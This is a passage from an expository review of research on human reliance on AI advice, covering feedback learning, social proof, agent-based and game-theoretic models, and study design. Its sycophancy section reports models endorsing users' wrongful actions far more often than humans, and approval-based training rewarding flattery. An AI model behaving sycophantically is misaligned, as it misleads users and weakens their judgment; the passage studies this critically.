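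The students learned more than the physicians, probably because they found out after each conversation whether the AI had been right. The physicians found out only whether a patient had recovered, and no single recovery could contradict a label that indicated a change in the odds. The Beta model assumes that every outcome is already marked as a success or a failure for the AI, but outcomes in medicine mostly aren't. A hospital that wants its staff to learn from experience therefore needs to do the comparison for them, for example by reporting how often flagged and unflagged patients turned out to have the disease.

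### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

People who can't see outcomes judge an adviser by other signs, such as whether it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) describes an experiment that varied how often advisers agreed with participants separately from how often the advisers were right. When participants received no feedback, the trust they reported depended on agreement and not on accuracy, though accuracy had some effect on how much the advice changed their confidence. Agreement also mattered to participants who received feedback.

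Valuing agreement is reasonable if the adviser reaches its answers independently. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the man is right 70% of the time, the assistant is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so when they agree, the shared answer is right 0.56/0.62, or 90%, of the time. When they disagree, the assistant is right only 63% of the time.

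But if the assistant repeats the man's opinion, they always agree, and the shared answer is right only 70% of the time. He feels as if he has a second opinion, but he has only heard his own again. People seem to overlook this lack of independence in other cases too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw AI advice broken down by the type of data behind it. They relied on the AI more when the parts agreed, even though agreement did not indicate whether the AI was correct.

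### How user approval shapes the AI

While people learn whether to rely on an AI, companies also use their reactions to change it. A common method is to collect users' ratings of a model's answers and train the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. How useful the ratings are for training depends on whether users can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Suppose users choose between a correct answer they won't like and a wrong one that agrees with them. Let $q$ be the share of users who can check, all of whom choose the correct answer, and let $g$ be the share of the others who prefer the agreeable one. The wrong answer wins a majority if

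$$(1-q)\,g > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If $g$ is 0.6, this happens whenever fewer than one user in six can check the answer. Companies can avoid the problem when answers can be tested automatically, as computer code often can. There is no such test for whether the man is making a fuss about his headache or was unfair to his sister.

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often on average. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one post by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a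 tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues tested how such answers affect people in three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two of them, people imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. After eight rounds, people with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people with the critical one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends in other ways.

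They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Knowing that advice comes from an AI does not seem to protect people from its influence. In one of the imagined disputes, participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI rather than a person had written it, but it changed their judgments just as much.

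These results support the worry about using approval as a training signal, but they leave several steps untested. The researchers did not train a model on the participants' ratings to see whether it became more agreeable. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to participants' stated willingness to return after one reply or conversation, and the researchers did not track whether they returned. The comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from flattery rather than criticism. In the real conflicts, some participants who felt more sure they were right may have been correct.

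The sycophantic answers were given to people seeking general personal advice, but the same mechanism could easily affect health advice, where relatives' reassurances already swayed OpenAI's health tool in borderline cases. A worried person who gets a reassuring answer will probably rate it well long before they can know whether it was correct.

### Absorbing an AI's bias

An AI can also change how people judge things before they see its advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition AI trained on these answers answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

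The AI exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If the answers in the training data are random except that 53% of them are "sad", a system that always guesses "sad" will match 53% of them, and no other strategy can do better. When Glickman and Sharot trained their AI on such data, it called every set sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same small bias, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

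Next, 50 new people judged each set of faces, saw the biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. Before working with the AI, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last of six blocks with it, they had absorbed its bias and answered "more sad" 61.4% of the time even before seeing its answer to a set.

Another group saw answers from people instead of the AI, and their judgments did not shift significantly. This was partly because the AI's answers were more biased than the people's, and partly because participants paid more attention to an AI. They changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the AI and 11% of disagreements with a person. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, participants still picked up some of the bias, but less of it.

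The same process can improve people's judgment. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high, their estimates rose by 2 points. Relative to where people started, the two algorithms influenced them equally, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. They therefore had less reason to correct for the biased one's influence.

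Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, though they followed it only from people to an AI and on to new people. They did not train a second AI on the new people's answers, so it is unknown whether the bias would keep growing. They also do not know how long the effect lasts.

A lasting effect would make reliance harder to measure. RAIR and RSR count only cases where a person's first decision differs from the AI's advice, and they assume the AI did not influence that decision. If the radiologist's tool slightly over-reports nodules, a year of working with it might lead her to over-report them too. She and the tool would then disagree less often, both ratios would exclude their shared false alarms, and she might take the growing agreement as proof that the tool is good. Her hospital could detect the drift by occasionally having her read old scans with known outcomes without the AI, and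 comparing her errors with those she made before the tool arrived.

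## How reliance spreads through a group

Radiologists watch one another, so a hospital could know exactly how each of them learns from experience and still misjudge how much the department will come to rely on an AI tool. Suppose there are ten radiologists. One accepts the tool's answers without checking, whatever the others do. The second does so once she sees one colleague doing it, the third once he sees two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. Each person who stops checking prompts the next to stop, until nobody checks. If the second radiologist instead needed to see two colleagues, the first would still accept every answer, but the other nine would keep checking because none of them would stop after seeing only one colleague do so.

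A researcher who tested each radiologist alone would find one careless person and nine careful ones in each department. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described threshold models of this kind in 1978.

There is some evidence that AI use spreads between colleagues. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers after the company introduced AI agents that write and run code. They compared engineers in the same division and week. An engineer's odds of trying one of the agents, Copilot CLI, for the first time were 54% higher when at least a quarter of their usual code reviewers had used it in the previous two weeks than when none had. The odds were 82% higher when their manager had used it, and 216% higher when more than a quarter of the engineers under their manager's manager had. If 2% of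 engineers without such colleagues tried the agent in a given week, 216% higher odds would mean that about 6% of engineers with them did.

Some of this may not be influence. Similar engineers tend to work together and might have tried the agent at the same time anyway, and some managers may have told their teams to use it. The study also measures use rather than reliance, so an engineer who reviews every line the agent writes counts the same as one who reviews none.

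People can also rely on AI differently when they decide together. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that groups relied on AI more than individuals did, whether or not the AI was right. Averaging the reliance of people tested alone would have underestimated the groups' reliance.

### Working alone, accepting or checking

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) studies these effects with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simulated people follow simple rules and affect one another. In most runs, 400 people each face 100 tasks in turn. The AI's answer to a task can be correct (1 point), partly right (half a point) or wrong (no points), and the AI is wrong more often on harder tasks. For each task, a person can work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it.

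People choose by comparing the utility of the three actions, which is the score they expect minus the effort. Let $P_C$, $P_P$ and $P_W$ be the chances a person gives to the AI's answer being correct, partly right or wrong, and let $p$ be their chance of solving the task unaided. Then

$$U_{\text{alone}} = p - k_{\text{alone}},$$

$$U_{\text{accept}} = P_C + \tfrac{1}{2}P_P - k_{\text{AI}},$$

$$U_{\text{verify}} = P_C + \tfrac{1}{2}(1+m)P_P + e\,p\,P_W - k_{\text{AI}} - k_{\text{check}}.$$

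The $k$ terms are the costs of working alone, using the AI and checking. $m$ is the chance that a check completes a partly right answer, and $e$ is the chance that it catches a wrong one, in which case the person tries to solve the task herself. The first two terms of $U_{\text{accept}}$ add up to the score the person expects from the AI, and Biswas uses this sum as the measure of trust.

Suppose a person puts the three chances at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so that her trust is 0.7. Let $p = 0.5$, $m = 0.5$, $e = 0.6$, $k_{\text{alone}} = 0.05$, $k_{\text{AI}} = 0$ and $k_{\text{check}} = 0.10$. Working alone then has a utility of 0.45, accepting 0.70 and verifying 0.71. People don't always take the best option, so the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(\theta U)$, where $U$ is the action's utility and $\theta$ is how decisively people respond to differences in utility. With Biswas's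 value of $\theta = 10$, she verifies 51% of the time, accepts 46% of the time and works alone 4% of the time.

After each task, people update their beliefs about the AI using running totals like those in Guo and Yang's model, but with three totals instead of two. A person who checks the answer adds to the total that matches how good it actually was. A person who accepts it without checking adds a smaller amount, and may record the answer as better than it was. People who stop checking therefore learn less about the AI, and what they learn is too favourable.

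The simulation's overreliance score is an average over all tasks, where accepting a wrong answer unchecked counts as 1 and accepting a partly right one unchecked counts as 0.5. A wrong answer counts even if the person would have made the same mistake alone, so the score isn't comparable with one based on RSR. Before people influence one another, the score ranges from about 0.02 on easy tasks to 0.38 on hard tasks with a poor AI. With a good AI, the score on hard tasks is 0.16.

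### Sharing experience and sharing opinions

It seems natural to expect that connecting people would make overreliance spread, but in this model connection alone mostly makes people agree. In the simplest version, each person's trust $\tau_i$ moves part of the way towards an average of other people's:

$$\tau_i' = (1-h)\,\tau_i + h\sum_j w_{ij}\tau_j.$$

Here $h$ is how far people move and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$. Suppose three doctors have trust of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, weigh everyone equally (themselves included), and move halfway. Their trust becomes 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45, which is closer together, but the average is still 0.6. The average stays the same whenever everyone's opinion receives the same total weight, because each person pulls the others as much as the others pull them.

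The average changes if one doctor has more influence than the others. If all three give their full weight to the doctor at 0.9, their trust becomes 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60, and the average rises to 0.75. Biswas shows that the expected average stays the same if people's influence is unrelated to how much they trust the AI. One department might follow an enthusiast and another a sceptic, and these shifts would cancel out across many departments, but patients in each department would still be treated by doctors whose trust had shifted.

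Biswas also distinguishes sharing experiences from sharing opinions. When the best-connected people started out very trusting of the AI but shared only their experiences of using it, average trust ended at 0.516, compared with 0.513 without them. Their enthusiasm didn't spread because their reports reflected the AI's real performance. When people shared opinions instead, average trust ended at 0.549 with trusting people at the centre of the network, 0.530 when connections were unrelated to trust, and 0.455 with wary people at the centre. Having wary people at the centre also lowered overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272.

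These results depend on people sharing a fair sample of their experience. If they mostly pass on success stories, as the Singapore doctors probably did, average trust will rise much as it does with biased opinions. Biswas notes a related exception when people learn mostly from colleagues whose tasks are much easier or harder than their own.

Agreement can also change reliance without changing average trust. Suppose the three doctors accept the AI's answers without checking them whenever their trust is above 0.5. At first two of them do, but if they keep averaging their trust until they all reach 0.6, all three will. In Biswas's simulations such effects were too small to notice. With a poor AI and hard tasks, overreliance was 0.30 or 0.31 whether the network was random or had a few very well-connected people, and whether or not people avoided counting the same source twice.

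A group can agree and still be wrong. *Networks* (2016), a review of economic research, explains that when people average their neighbours' beliefs, a large group learns efficiently only if the influence of its most prominent members fades as the group grows. If a department takes its opinion of a tool from one admired consultant, it may also adopt any mistake she has made about it.

### When unchecked use looks normal

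Social proof has a much larger effect in the model. Biswas adds a term to the utility of accepting:

$$U_{\text{accept}} \leftarrow U_{\text{accept}} + s\,\pi.$$

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value. $\pi$ is the share of a person's neighbours, weighted by influence, who accepted the AI's answer without checking it on the previous task, and $s$ is the strength of social proof. The extra term represents how much more normal accepting feels, not evidence about the AI.

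If $s = 0.3$ and half her neighbours accept the AI's advice unchecked, the earlier person who verified 51% of the time now values accepting at 0.85 instead of 0.70. She accepts 79% of the time and verifies 19% of the time, although her opinion of the AI hasn't changed. Her neighbours then see one more person who usually doesn't check.

In the simulations with a poor AI and hard tasks, raising $s$ from 0 to 0.6 reduced verification from 0.29 of all choices to 0.002 and increased overreliance from 0.30 to 0.52. Overreliance was then about as high as it could go, because the AI's answers were worth roughly half a point on average. Most of both changes had happened by $s = 0.3$, where verification was 0.04 and overreliance was 0.49.

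It is unclear whether such values of $s$ are realistic. A correct answer is worth 1, so $s = 0.3$ means that seeing every colleague accept unchecked answers is as persuasive as learning that the AI is right 30 percentage points more often. An effect this large may be plausible, because the evaluators in Almog's experiment implied a reliance penalty of 0.36 on the same scale. Social proof acts like a negative penalty that grows as more people accept unchecked answers.

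### Comparing the remedies

Biswas tried three remedies, starting from $s = 0.3$. One made verification visible, so that people found checking more attractive when their neighbours checked. Another damped social proof by 40%, as a company might do by hiding how often colleagues accept the AI's answers. The last cut the cost of checking by three quarters. Regret in the table is the average utility people lost by not choosing the best action:

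| | Verification | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Visible verification | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Damped social proof | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Cheaper checking | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Damping social proof reduced overreliance from 0.49 to 0.39, and making verification visible reduced it to zero. Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier.

The interventions differed greatly in strength, though. Visible verification was set to 1.0, so seeing every neighbour check added as much to the appeal of checking as turning a wrong answer into a right one. A display on a hospital's screens is unlikely to have that much effect, and at lower strengths the recovery was only partial. Damping reduced the appeal of accepting by at most 0.12, and easier checking reduced the burden of checking by about 0.11 on an average hard task. These two are similar enough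 in strength to compare, and damping worked only slightly better.

The rise in regret when checking gets easier is also less worrying than it looks, because regret is measured against the best available action. Easier checking improves that action, so a person who keeps accepting unchecked answers has higher regret even if she is no worse off than before.

A bigger doubt is whether seeing others check makes people check more. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), another theoretical model, assumes that checking becomes more worthwhile when neighbours check too. If so, making checks visible should increase checking. But it could also reduce it, because a radiologist who knows that a colleague will read the scan after her may decide that her own check matters less.

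People may also stop checking AI output for reasons other than imitation. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, treats the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing what leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two colleagues use AI to write a joint report. If both check its work, the report is good and each gets 3 points. If neither does, each gets 2. If only one checks, she gets 1 for doing all the work and the other gets 4. Each gains a point by not checking, whatever the other does, so neither checks and they end with 2 points each instead of 3. Showing them that colleagues check wouldn't help, since each would still gain by leaving the work to the other. Hila instead suggests discussion within small groups and institutional rules, such as audits, that change the payoffs.

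### The condition for a tipping point

Biswas also derives a simplified equation that shows when social proof can produce a tipping point, where a small change moves a group from mostly checking to mostly accepting:

$$u = \sigma\big(\theta(su - c)\big), \qquad \text{where} \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $u$ is the share of people who accept unchecked answers, $\theta$ is again how decisively people choose, $s$ is the strength of social proof, and $c$ is the advantage of being careful when nobody else accepts unchecked answers. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the pull of social proof, $su$, and $c$ into a probability. If the two are equal, half the people accept. The equation requires the share who accept to equal the share who would accept after seeing how many others do.

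The form of the equation comes from Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, who showed that a group can settle into more than one pattern of behaviour once social influence passes a threshold. To find the threshold here, imagine plotting both sides of the equation against $u$. The left side is a straight line with a slope of 1. The right side is an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than $\theta s/4$. The curve can cross the line more than once only if it is steeper than the line somewhere, so there can be two stable outcomes only if

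$$\theta s > 4.$$

With $\theta = 10$ and $s = 0.6$, $\theta s$ is 6, which passes the test. But $c$ must also be in the right range. The curve just touches the line at

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{4}{6}}\right) \approx 0.21 \text{ and } 0.79,$$

and putting these values back into the equation gives $c \approx 0.26$ and $c \approx 0.34$. Between these limits there are two stable outcomes. Outside them there is only one.

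Suppose two hospitals have the same tool and the same kind of staff, with $c = 0.30$. In the first, 40% of the staff accept unchecked answers at first. The equation gives 35% the next time they choose, then 29%, and the share keeps falling to about 7%. In the second, 60% accept them at first, and the share climbs to about 93%. Raising $c$ to 0.33 would have little effect in the second hospital. Its staff would return to checking only if $c$ rose above about 0.34, and they would then keep checking even if $c$ went back to 0.30. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

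The full simulation showed no such tipping point. Verification fell smoothly as social proof grew, and for any given $s$, populations that started with low or high trust ended in the same place, even when Biswas raised $\theta$ to 30. The simplified equation assumes everyone faces the same fixed $c$. In the simulation, people differed in skill and trust, tasks varied, and the advantage of care changed as beliefs did, so people didn't all switch together. Biswas expects real overreliance to build gradually too, which would make it harder to notice.

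Most of the collapse in checking happened where the equation rules out a tipping point. Social proof can still magnify small changes there. At $s = 0.3$, $\theta s$ is only 3, and $c = 0.15$ gives $u = 0.5$. If $c$ rises to 0.16 and people still believe that half of their colleagues accept unchecked answers, the share who accept them falls to 47.5%. But people then see less unchecked use around them and become more careful, and the share settles at about 40%. An experiment that tested people one at a time would find a drop of 2.5 percentage points, only a quarter of the eventual effect.

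### When developers adapt too

The AI in Biswas's model stays the same however people use it. In practice, a company may spend less on safety if its customers never check. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models both companies and customers with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common as people copy them.

The paper defines trust as monitoring less, an idea it takes from *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025). This makes trust a behaviour, whereas Lee and See treat it as an attitude. Researchers can easily observe how much a user monitors a system, but this doesn't distinguish a user who is confident in the system from one who is too busy to check it.

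Each user meets a developer for 10 rounds. The developer supplies either safe AI, which costs 0.5 a round to make, or unsafe AI, which can bring a penalty. Users choose among five strategies. The first three are to always use the AI, to never use it, or to check every round and stop using it if it was unsafe. Users following the fourth or fifth strategy also start by checking every round. In the fourth, they check only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row, which is trust in the paper's sense. In the fifth, they keep checking safe developers every round, but after three unsafe rounds they stop using the AI and check only a quarter of the time.

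The paper's standard values are a benefit of 4 to the user from safe AI, a loss of 0.8 from unsafe AI, and a benefit of 4 to the developer when someone uses its product. With a penalty of 0.1 and a monitoring cost of 0.5 per check, the average payoffs per round are:

| User's strategy | User, safe AI | User, unsafe AI | Developer, safe AI | Developer, unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
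| Never use | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Check every round | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check less after safe rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check less after unsafe rounds | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

When users check, developers do better by being safe, because unsafe developers lose their customers. But when developers are safe, users who never check do best, so that strategy spreads. Developers can then earn 3.90 instead of 3.50 by cutting corners on safety. Users bear the burden of their own checks while everyone benefits from the pressure on developers, so each user is tempted to leave the checking to others, as Hila's colleagues are.

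For very large populations, Bashir and colleagues describe the change in each strategy's share $x_i$ as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}),$$

where $f_i$ is the strategy's average payoff and $\bar{f}$ is the average payoff of everyone on the same side of the game. A strategy grows if it earns more than average. They identify three main long-run outcomes, each of which is stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a small disturbance, under different conditions:

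| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI, and developers make it unsafe | Unsafe AI does users more harm than good |
| Everyone uses unsafe AI | Unsafe AI still does users more good than harm, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Everyone uses safe AI | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

None of these conditions depends on the cost of monitoring. In the third outcome, users don't check at all, and the penalty alone keeps developers building safe AI. But a large penalty can't get a population to start using AI if nobody uses it already, because a developer who pays for safety there still has no customers. If unsafe AI is harmful and the penalty is large, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and the population's starting point determines which one it reaches.

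In simulated runs with a penalty of 0.1, well below the cost of safety, the outcome depended on the cost of monitoring. When that cost was low, developers supplied safe AI. At 0.5, behaviour cycled: users stopped checking, developers cut corners, and users started checking again. At 1, most users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and people eventually gave up on the AI. The paper concludes that good outcomes need both meaningful penalties and low-cost monitoring. Its results are a little more encouraging, since low-cost monitoring made up for the weak penalty in these runs, and a strong penalty can keep AI safe without monitoring once everyone uses the AI.

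A few users who keep checking can also help sustain safe AI development. In a second set of simulations, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error from their own payoffs instead of copying others, and occasionally tried a strategy at random. Safe development now persisted at a monitoring cost of 1, partly because some users kept checking. It collapsed at a cost of 2, but when random trials were ten times as frequent, 56% of developers still supplied safe AI.

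Nobody has fitted either model to data on how people behave. Biswas checked only that the simulation reproduced some familiar patterns, such as lower trust after people see a poor AI's errors, and Bashir and colleagues chose their payoffs for illustration. A monitoring cost of 0.5 therefore doesn't correspond to any known number of minutes or pounds, and a hospital can't use the limits of 0.26 and 0.34 as targets.

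Checking is also more informative in the game than it usually is. A user learns from one check whether the developer has been safe, whereas the physicians in Vinas's experiments treated 60 patients without discovering that an AI's label was worthless. The man with the headache is even less likely to find out whether the company behind his assistant tested it properly. He depends on checks by people with more time and knowledge, such as hospitals, journalists and regulators. If they start checking less because everyone else seems to trust the assistant, he will probably be among the last to find out.

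## Building and testing a model of context

Each model so far covers one influence on reliance: a penalty for being seen to follow an AI, a running record of its successes and failures, or the pull of what colleagues do. All three affect a radiologist at once, but only some affect the man with the headache. A model that covers both people must include each influence and have a way to tell them apart in data.

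### Four places where context can enter

Context can change a person's starting beliefs, meaning how reliable she expects an AI to be before she has used it. It can change her payoffs, meaning what she gains or loses by following or rejecting advice, including other people's opinion of her. It can also change the feedback she sees about whether the advice was right, and the links between people that determine whose behaviour she sees and copies.

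Role, setting, norms and culture can each affect more than one part of the model. Role affects starting beliefs through training, and payoffs through liability and authority, as when a nurse has to persuade a doctor before rejecting a recommendation. Setting affects payoffs through the stakes, and it largely determines the feedback, since biopsies are available in hospitals but not at home. Injunctive norms affect payoffs through approval or disapproval, while descriptive norms work through links. Culture probably works mostly through starting beliefs, including how much doubt people read into "probably", but it could also affect payoffs if contradicting a superior has worse consequences in some countries than in others.

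*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) found that people's prior beliefs largely explained why they used advice from an AI differently from advice from a person. It also found support for this in other countries and among experts judging skin conditions.

### One rule for the radiologist and the phone user

The rule below is a synthesis of the threshold, learning and group models. Nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose a person and an AI disagree and exactly one of them is right. The person follows the AI if

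$$q\,L_R - (1-q)\,L_F - \lambda + s\pi \ge 0.$$

Here $q$ is her estimate of the probability that the AI is right this time. $L_R$ is what she loses by rejecting right advice, and $L_F$ is what she loses by following wrong advice. As before, $\lambda$ is the reliance penalty, $s$ is the strength of social proof and $\pi$ is the share of people around her who follow the AI. If $L_R$ and $L_F$ both equal one and she sees nobody else's choices, the rule is the same as Almog's threshold.

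Her belief $q$ comes from the Beta model, which weights successes and failures equally for simplicity. The table shows the model's starting totals as an imagined record of right and wrong answers.

The radiologist's tool has flagged an area that looks to her like an old scar, and following it means ordering a test. The man was inclined to see a doctor, and following his assistant means staying at home. The values are invented, but the losses match the earlier example in which a test or a visit costs 1 unit, a missed disease costs 20, and a lawsuit adds another 20 for the radiologist:

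| | Where context enters | Radiologist | Man with a headache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined record at the start | Starting beliefs | 1 right, 19 wrong | 9 right, 1 wrong |
| Outcomes counted since | Feedback | 2 right, 78 wrong | 40 right, 0 wrong |
| Resulting $q$ | | 3/100 = 0.03 | 49/50 = 0.98 |
| $L_R$ | Payoffs | 39 | 1 |
| $L_F$ | Payoffs | 1 | 19 |
| $\lambda$ | Payoffs | 0.30 | 0 |
| $s\pi$ | Links | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0 |
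| Left side of the rule | | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Both follow the AI, but for different reasons. The radiologist thinks the flag is almost certainly wrong but orders the test anyway. Without the threat of a lawsuit, $L_R$ would be 19, the left side would be −0.50, and she would dismiss the flag. She would also dismiss it if none of her colleagues followed such flags.

The man's decision depends on feedback. He has counted all 40 earlier answers as right because nothing seemed to go wrong. If he had learned that two of them were wrong, his $q$ would be 47/50, or 0.94, the left side would be −0.20, and he would see a doctor. Telling him about lawsuits or colleagues would not change his decision. The radiologist already knows that her tool raises many false alarms, so telling her that would not help much.

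The rule adds the influences together, but they may interact. For example, high stakes could make a person pay more attention to feedback, and then changing the payoffs would also change her beliefs.

### Why a direct comparison identifies nothing

Suppose researchers find that clinicians follow an AI in 40% of disagreements and phone users in 70%. The gap of −30 percentage points is a sum:

$$-30 = \Delta_{\text{beliefs}} + \Delta_{\text{payoffs}} + \Delta_{\text{feedback}} + \Delta_{\text{links}} + \Delta_{\text{task}}.$$

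This comparison gives one equation with five unknowns, so it cannot identify any of them. A term is identified when only one value of it fits the data. Here, payoffs could account for all 30 points, or they could lower clinicians' reliance by 50 points while links raise it by 20. Having a million participants in each group would make the 30-point estimate very precise, but it still would not identify the terms on the right side of the equation.

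The comparison of dermatologists with people who judged paintings has the same problem, so *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) treats the difference as only descriptive. In data on trip planning, people seemed to cope worse with bad AI advice as the trips became more complex, but much of that pattern disappeared once Liu adjusted for how well they had done before seeing the advice.

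If language models could stand in for human participants, researchers could cheaply vary one thing at a time. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compared simulated users with results from a study of 50 people and found large errors in how much the simulated users relied on AI in different subjects. The comparison used only one small human study, so it doesn't show that simulation can never work, but researchers don't yet have a good substitute for human participants.

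### Data that can separate the terms

In a factorial vignette experiment, each participant reads a story in which the researchers vary several details independently. Suppose 800 radiologists read about a flagged scan, and the story varies whether the hospital keeps dismissed flags on record, whether the head of department admires independence, whether most colleagues follow the flags, and how accurate the tool has been. With two versions of each detail, there are 16 stories, each read by 50 radiologists. The effect of each detail is still estimated by comparing 400 radiologists with the other 400, so its margin of error is about 7 percentage points. It is harder to tell whether two details reinforce each other, because the margin of error for that is about 14 points.

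Vignettes are best at separating payoffs from beliefs. They are much worse for studying the effects of feedback, because reading that a tool missed a tumour last month is very different from having missed one yourself. They also record what people say they would do rather than what they do.

An experiment can isolate the reliance penalty by varying only what the evaluator sees. Almog did this on Upwork, so workers' beliefs about the AI were the same on average in both groups and cancel out of the comparison. He points out that the behavior of the judges facing re-election is harder to interpret, because public scrutiny and their career incentives rose together. His earlier video-call experiment isolates the effect of being seen more fully than the Upwork one, because it attached no money or reputation to being seen.

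Even with this clean design, researchers need more data to estimate $\lambda$. Workers switched in 64% of disagreements in private and 56% in public, so Almog's model implies that their confidence lay between the public and private thresholds in 8% of disagreements. $\lambda$ would be 0.08 if each percentage point of confidence in that range accounted for 1% of disagreements, and 0.04 if each accounted for 2%. Researchers could settle this by asking workers how confident they are before showing them the advice.

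Observing the same person in two settings controls for differences between people, such as skill, temperament and upbringing. A radiologist could read similar scans with the same tool in a training room, where nobody records her responses, and in a department where the head sees them. Researchers should randomize the order of the settings and change only one feature at a time, or the model's terms will be confounded again.

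Such comparisons can mislead when the same cases are used to measure both a person's skill and their gain from AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, compared 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without AI. When they used all the cases, radiologists who had made larger errors without AI seemed to gain significantly more from it. But a radiologist who is unlucky on a few unaided cases will look less skilled than she is, and will then seem to improve with AI when her results return to their usual level. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and the gain from AI on another, the relationship was no longer significant.

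Usage logs collected over time are the best source of evidence on feedback. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who accepts an AI's suggestions quickly, becomes cautious after some bad ones, and relaxes again as it proves reliable. In a single snapshot, two radiologists who each accept half of their tool's flags look identical, even if a year ago one accepted 80% and the other 20%.

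A software update is a useful test because it changes the tool on a known date. If acceptance jumps on the day of the announcement, beliefs about the update are probably the cause. If it changes gradually, and only after people have seen some outcomes, feedback is the better explanation. Liu describes a similar chess experiment in which the AI's quality fell partway through. Players' performance dropped sharply, then partly recovered as they adapted.

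Logs can also reveal behaviour that a survey of trust would miss. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that senior clinicians checked the AI's output significantly more actively than junior ones, although they rated their trust in it slightly higher (5.37 versus 4.94 out of 7). The study included only 16 clinicians, and logs don't show why the senior ones checked more. They might have more to lose, or know where to look.

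The effects of links between colleagues are the hardest to isolate, because colleagues also share a tool and a boss, and often have similar temperaments. The study of Microsoft engineers had this problem. A hospital could avoid it by randomly choosing which radiologists see how often their colleagues accept the AI's flags.

### Sharing information across hospitals

A hospital that has just bought a tool has little data of its own. Suppose its radiologists have followed 14 of the first 20 recommendations, or 70%, while the average at other hospitals is 50%. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the hospital's rate reliably, but using 50% would ignore the only local evidence. A hierarchical model combines the two by treating each hospital's true rate as one draw from a wider population of hospitals.

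If the average elsewhere counts as 30 cases, it contributes 15 followed recommendations out of 30, and the estimate is

$$\frac{14 + 15}{20 + 30} = \frac{29}{50} = 58\%.$$

If people followed $y$ of $n$ recommendations locally, and the average rate elsewhere, $m$, is given the weight of $M$ cases, the estimate is $(y + mM)/(n + M)$. The local data count for more as they accumulate. With $m = 0.5$ and $M = 30$, if people followed 140 of 200 recommendations, or 70%, the estimate would be 155/230, or 67%.

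The weight of 30 should come from how much hospitals differ. If their true rates follow a Beta distribution, the standard deviation between them is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(M+1)}$, which is about 9 percentage points here. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the average from other hospitals would count as about 5 cases and the estimate would be 66%. If it were 5 points, the average would count as 99 cases and the estimate would be 53%.

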